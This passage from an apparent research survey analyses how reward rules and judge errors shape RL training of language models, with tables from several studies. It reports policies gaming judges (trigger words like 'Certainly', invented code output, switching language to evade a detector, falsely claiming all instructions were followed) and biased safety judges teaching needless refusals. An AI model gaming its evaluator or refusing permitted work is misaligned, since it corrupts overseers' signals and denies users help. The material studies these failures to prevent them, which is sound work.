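Partial credit can provide an update when no response meets every criterion. AdvancedIF's hybrid reward, for example, averages an all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of criteria met. If every response to a prompt misses at least one criterion, the all-or-nothing reward is the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor of one half on the fraction, which leaves exactly the advantages that the fraction alone would give. On the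 hardest prompts, a hybrid reward therefore lets meeting some criteria make up for missing others as much as a plain sum does.

Such mixtures did not clearly help in the AdvancedIF and programming experiments described earlier.

*Rubrics to Tokens* instead gives credit to individual tokens. A separate model estimates how relevant each token in a response is to each criterion, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies this score by +1 if the response met the criterion and by −1 if it failed. It then normalizes the results across the tokens within the response, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the average to the response's ordinary advantage.

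Because the method compares tokens within one response, it can update the model even when every response in the group fails. If an instruction forbids the word "ride", training can discourage that word without discouraging the rest of the text. In the full answer about keyless cars, training could in principle discourage only the details that would help a thief.

The table shows accuracy on MulDimIF, a test of instructions with several kinds of constraint:

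| Model | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing with token credit | Fractional | Fractional with token credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.3% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 71.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.8% | 68.6% | 56.9% | 66.3% |

Token credit helped in every case and added only 8.5% overhead to training. With two of the three models, it helped the fractional reward more than the all-or-nothing one. The opposite should have happened if its main benefit were to fill in missing updates, so identifying which words were at fault probably mattered more than having more groups to learn from. Without token credit, the all-or-nothing reward matched or beat the fractional one with all three models, which also suggests that sparsity was not a serious obstacle here.

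The token scores have to be accurate. With random numbers in their place, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on IFEval, another test of following instructions, compared with 83.0% with no token credit. The method also has trouble with omissions. In one of the paper's examples, a response had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:", and the relevance scores were low throughout. If a response to the car question left out the advice for owners, it would likewise contain no words that caused the failure.

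## What judge errors do under each rule

Most of the calculations so far assume that the judge is right. A false pass is a verdict that a response meets a criterion when it doesn't, and a false failure is the reverse. For a safety criterion, a false pass lets a harmful response through and a false failure flags a harmless one.

Errors of both kinds can be random or systematic. A random error is equally likely for any two responses of the same true quality, while a systematic error depends on something in the prompt or the response, such as a topic or a stock phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect judges and concluded that this difference matters more than how often the judge is wrong. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false passes that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it.

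### Ten criteria with random errors

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. The judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets and wrongly passes 10% of those it doesn't, and the errors are independent. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a perfect response earns 1 with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. A response that misses one criterion earns 1 with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or 6.3%. Under an equal-weight sum, the perfect response earns 0.95 on average and the other earns 0.865.

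With n criteria, a false-failure rate of a and a false-pass rate of b, the gaps between the two averages are

$$\text{gap}_{\text{all}} = (1-a)^{n-1}(1-a-b) \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1-a-b}{n}$$

The all-or-nothing gap is more than six times as large, but the rewards also vary more from one judging to the next, so the gap has to be compared with that noise:

| | All-or-nothing | Equal-weight sum |
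|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 0.536 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.547 | 0.100 |
| Gap divided by standard deviation | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Perfect response scores higher | 56% | 67% |
| Tie | 41% | 25% |
| Faulty response scores higher | 3% | 8% |

The rules perform similarly by this measure. The all-or-nothing reward ranks the faulty response first less often, but it also gives both responses the same score more often.

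The sum is much better at telling weaker responses apart. A response with two faults earns the all-or-nothing reward only 0.7% of the time, so the gap between one fault and two is 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 under the sum.

He and colleagues conjectured that fractional credit did worse in their AdvancedIF experiment partly because it passes on more of the judge's errors. The calculation supports this only slightly, and only for responses that are nearly perfect. Such responses were probably common, since their original model met every criterion in about half of the test conversations.

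When perfect responses are rare, false passes can account for much of the reward. If 5% of responses are perfect, 50% have one fault and 45% have more, faulty responses earn over half of the all-or-nothing rewards. A perfect response is still much more likely to be rewarded than a faulty one, so the average update moves the model in the right direction, but many of the responses that training reinforces are flawed.

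### False passes against false failures

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the two error rates affect group-relative training on a pass/fail reward. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The numerator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It is negative for a judge that passes incorrect responses more often than correct ones. In their model, any positive index eventually leads to correct responses, with noise affecting only the speed, and a negative index leads to incorrect ones. Their experiments on writing Python programs showed the predicted reversal.

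A policy can learn at different speeds from two judges with the same index, because σ depends on the type of error and on how often the policy succeeds. If 10% of responses are correct, the difference in advantage is 3.3 without errors. It drops to 2.3 if the judge wrongly fails half of the correct responses, and to 1.0 if it wrongly passes half of the incorrect ones. When 90% of responses are correct, the last two figures swap. False passes should therefore do more damage early in training or on hard tasks, and false failures should do more once the policy usually succeeds.

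Experiments that vary the two rates separately have given conflicting results about which is worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task software can check exactly, and added errors to the checker. The table gives the share of new problems solved in one attempt.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
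|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false passes, 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random false passes, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false failures, 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random false failures, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Random errors at these rates left most of the improvement intact. False passes were slightly worse for Qwen, but the higher rate of false failures was clearly worse for OLMo.

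*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false failures hurt small models faster than false passes on grade-school math. Sampling more responses per prompt did not close the gap, contrary to the prediction that noise affects only speed. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, false passes did more harm at an equal index. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes, 16.0 when most were false failures, and 20.8 without errors. The formula doesn't explain the Qwen result, but it may explain some of this disagreement, since correct programs were scarce in that experiment and OLMo eventually solved most of its problems.

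### Errors that depend on the response

The last two rows of the table are systematic errors, and they did far more damage than deciding half the verdicts by coin flip. With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving because nearly every answer passed. With "python", it learned to write code-like text and invent the output. According to Egashira and colleagues, rewarding a phrase that usually accompanies good answers leads to a plateau, while rewarding a common phrase that accompanies bad ones leads to collapse. A trigger that worked only half the time did little harm, even when it was "python".

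Wrong reference answers are another systematic error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on incorrect answers to math problems were 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate than models trained on clean data.

In the ten-criterion example, suppose the policy finds a phrase that always makes the judge pass the one criterion its responses fail. Its average all-or-nothing reward rises from 0.063 to 0.630, which is more than a perfect response earns (0.599), because the judge never wrongly fails that criterion. Under the sum, its reward rises from 0.865 to 0.955, just above a perfect response's 0.95. A conjunction therefore gives a strong incentive to trick the judge on whichever criterion a response fails.

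A trick that works on every criterion at once defeats both rules. The AdvancedIF policy's claims to have followed all instructions were such a trick. To stop it, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete response whose last sentence wasn't cut off. They report that this solved the problem and that the behavior returned without the extra criteria, although they give examples rather than rates. The all-or-nothing reward strengthened the effect of these criteria. In a rubric with seven other criteria, a response that fails one of the two additions loses the whole reward, whereas under fractional credit it would lose only a ninth.

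Systematic false failures have a different effect. Suppose the judge always marks one of the ten criteria as failed on questions about a certain medicine. Under a conjunction, every response to those questions earns zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. Under an equal-weight sum, every response loses 0.1, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average, so the policy can still learn the other nine criteria but not the tenth.

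If the error affects only some responses, the policy may learn to produce the others. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. If a safety judge flags good answers on a sensitive topic, the easiest way for the policy to avoid being flagged is to refuse.

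### How safety judges handle borderline answers

Safety judges do make this mistake. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge passed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger, advice on prevention or a legitimate alternative. OpenAI designed its safe-completion training to encourage this kind of response. A policy trained with the SARSteer judge would learn to stop after the refusal.

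Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models trained only on harmlessness had a more extreme version of the same bias.

The amount of bias needed to teach refusal depends on the rule. Suppose a harmless question contains an alarming word. A full answer deserves 1 for both helpfulness and safety, but the judge wrongly gives some full answers 0 for safety. A flat refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The second column below shows how often the judge must make this error before refusing earns as much on average as answering fully. The third column shows, for the earlier question about keyless cars, how much the judge must overrate the safety of the full answer (A) before it earns as much as the general answer (C).

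| Rule | Good answers wrongly flagged | Overrating of A's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 90% | 0.20 |
| Product | 90% | 0.28 |
| All-or-nothing, cutoffs of 0.5 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Safety gate that also pays for safety | 45% | 0.30 |

With a Lagrange multiplier of λ, refusing earns more reward on average than giving a good answer once the judge flags more than 0.9/λ of the good answers. That threshold is 36% when λ is 2.5, but it is above 100% when λ is 2/3, so refusing never earns more at that multiplier.

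These thresholds are high, but they apply to each kind of prompt separately. A judge that flags 5% of good answers overall may flag nearly all of them on one topic. On that topic, the model would learn nothing under the all-or-nothing reward and would learn to refuse under the other three rules. The all-or-nothing reward also loses its protection when a refusal counts as a full success, as it did in Meta's WaltzRL for prompts labeled as attacks. A bare refusal is then the better choice if the judge falsely flags any safe, informative responses.

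Overall agreement figures can hide such errors. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.67 for unsafe compliance. Each judge called only about 20 responses unsafe, and they disagreed on 12. They therefore agreed on little more than half of the responses that at least one of them flagged. The main judge agreed well with a human annotator, though, with a kappa of 0.92 on the English responses.

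Other studies also find that judges differ most on hard cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that two judges agreed much more often on borderline responses when they chose between two labels instead of three. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that all its judges rated fewer than 10% of violent queries as safe, but one judge differed from the rest on a less overt category of misuse.

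Developers may also struggle to make a judge apply their own policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests judges with altered definitions of safety, including an absurd one about ball sports, and argues that the judges have rigid priors. Content filtering left Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no usable verdict on more than 10% of one benchmark. A program that counts missing verdicts as failures would add another systematic error, concentrated on sensitive prompts.

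### Correlated errors

The 59.9% figure for a perfect response comes from multiplying ten pass rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose the judge instead misreads 5% of responses completely and fails every criterion they meet. Each criterion still has a 5% false-failure rate, but a perfect response now earns the all-or-nothing reward 95% of the time. The gap between a perfect response and one with a single fault grows from 0.98 to 2.3 standard deviations. Under the sum, the average rewards stay the same, but the errors no longer average out within a response, so the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.29 standard deviations.

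Per-criterion accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a judge marks a whole rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of their panel of leading models on medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of them; 10.3% of its verdicts were false passes and 6.8% were false failures. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. If errors were independent, these judges would match the panel on all ten verdicts for 15% and 44% of responses, respectively. These shares could be much higher if errors cluster in certain responses. Products of probabilities have the same problem.

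Errors can also be correlated across the responses to one prompt. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on programming problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed 10% of the test results in four different patterns:

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 0.884 | 0.884 |
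| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |

The scores are final rewards on 90 held-out problems, measured without added errors. Errors shared by the whole group did the least damage. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of every advantage, so if this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is still 80% of its correct value. Errors in single programs change how the programs rank against one another. Most of these error patterns had only one or two training runs, and the experiment drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a judge with a lasting blind spot would repeat the same errors.

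The team also used language models to predict the test results. Training with a judge of about 30 billion parameters led to a final score of 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of passing results, but a larger share of the passes the smaller one awarded were wrong.

### Training and calibrating the judge

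For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts for each criterion. They measured its agreement with people by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.515 before this training, 0.656 after supervised training on about 5,000 prompts, and 0.728 after reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. During reinforcement learning, its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the human ones. They found the trained judge harder to exploit than the original. But o3-mini, the judge that scored the benchmark, reached only 0.723, so the reported test results contain similar errors.

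A more accurate judge doesn't always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a far more accurate checker of math answers that raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points. They also describe a judge fine-tuned to resist known trigger tokens. The fine-tuning prevented every collapse caused by false passes in those experiments, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the judge 9% to 31% of the time.

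Using the judge's probabilities instead of hard verdicts can reduce the effect of its mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the general answer about keyless cars a 45% chance of being safe. A hard verdict with a cutoff of 50% fails the answer, so a product of helpfulness and safety gives it 0, less than the 0.10 for a refusal. Using the probability gives it 0.6 (its helpfulness) × 0.45, or 0.27. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that about 45% of the responses given a 45% chance are safe, and they don't help when the judge is confidently wrong.

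Gupta and Joshi describe a related result in mathematics. A checker whose positive verdicts were right only 25% to 39% of the time still improved training when its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote on the answer, but it made results worse when used to discard votes.

In a weighted sum, a developer can also give unreliable criteria less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found that safety rules with more evenly spread ratings matched human preferences less often, with a correlation as strong as −0.96 across ten rules. Their formula automatically gives such rules less weight. But it gives the most weight to a rule that rates every response the same, even though that rule can't distinguish between responses.

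Another approach is to estimate the error rates and correct for them, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* does. If the errors are independent, replacing each mark m with (m − b)/(1 − a − b) before multiplying makes the average reward exactly 1 for a perfect response and 0 for a faulty one. But in the ten-criterion example, the gap changes from 0.98 to 0.95 standard deviations, so the correction removes the bias without making the ranking clearer.

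### Several judges and targeted audits

If three judges make independent errors and the majority decides each criterion, the false-failure rate in the example drops from 5% to 0.7% and the false-pass rate from 10% to 2.8%. A perfect response then earns the all-or-nothing reward 93% of the time, and a response with one fault earns it 2.6% of the time. Requiring two judges to agree on every pass cuts false passes to 1% but nearly doubles false failures, so a perfect response earns the reward only 36% of the time.

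Real judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Asking one judge the same question in different words may help even less. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports an average agreement (kappa) of 0.747 among three versions of a judging prompt, but warns that the versions may share systematic errors.

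Human audits can find shared errors, and a conjunction makes it fairly clear where to look. In the ten-criterion example, 79% of the perfect responses that miss the reward are marked as failing exactly one criterion, so reviewing responses with a single failure would catch most of the perfect responses that were wrongly denied the reward. If every response to a class of prompts fails the same criterion, that criterion is also worth checking, because either the policy can't meet it or the judge can't detect when it does.

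A second model can do some of this auditing. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects a math answer. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. But auditing only failures misses false passes, which can become more common as the policy learns. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the judge often gave credit for claims it had inferred from context, or for text that was on topic but didn't make the required point. A developer should therefore audit a sample of passes too, and repeat the audit on the policy's current responses.

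### Margins on limits

Random errors matter less for a limit on average harm. If each safety score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 512 responses has an error of only about 0.009. Averaging doesn't reduce bias. In the car example, the best policy under a cost limit of 0.4 gives the full answer, A, a third of the time. If the judge overstates every safety score by 0.1, the measured costs of A and C fall to 0.7 and 0.1. The policy can then give A half the time with a measured average cost of 0.4, although the true average is 0.5. The multiplier can't correct this because it responds only to measured cost.

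Random errors cause bias when a method counts only the excess over a limit, as the rectified cost of Peng and colleagues does. If a response is exactly at the limit, and its score is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half, the method counts an excess of 0.1 half the time and zero otherwise. The response therefore appears to exceed the limit by 0.05 on average.

Limits on the share of unsafe responses are especially sensitive to false failures. If the judge flags 5% of safe responses and misses 10% of unsafe ones, the measured failure rate is 0.05 + 0.85f, where f is the true rate. A perfectly safe policy would have a measured failure rate of 5%, so it could meet a 1% limit only by avoiding the safe responses that the judge wrongly flags, which may mean refusing.

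The developer could allow for this by setting the measured limit at 5.85%, which corresponds to a true rate of 1%. But if the judge flags only 4% of safe responses, the same setting permits a true rate of about 2.2%. To enforce a strict limit, the developer therefore has to know the judge's error rates very precisely.

If the limit applies to an average, the developer can lower it by the judge's largest plausible bias. In the car example, lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 keeps the true average at 0.4 if the judge overstates safety by 0.1. If the judge turns out to be unbiased, the precaution reduces average helpfulness from 0.73 to 0.67. The confidence margin in HC-RLHF covers only sampling error, not judge bias. To estimate the bias, the developer needs people to score some of the policy's own responses.
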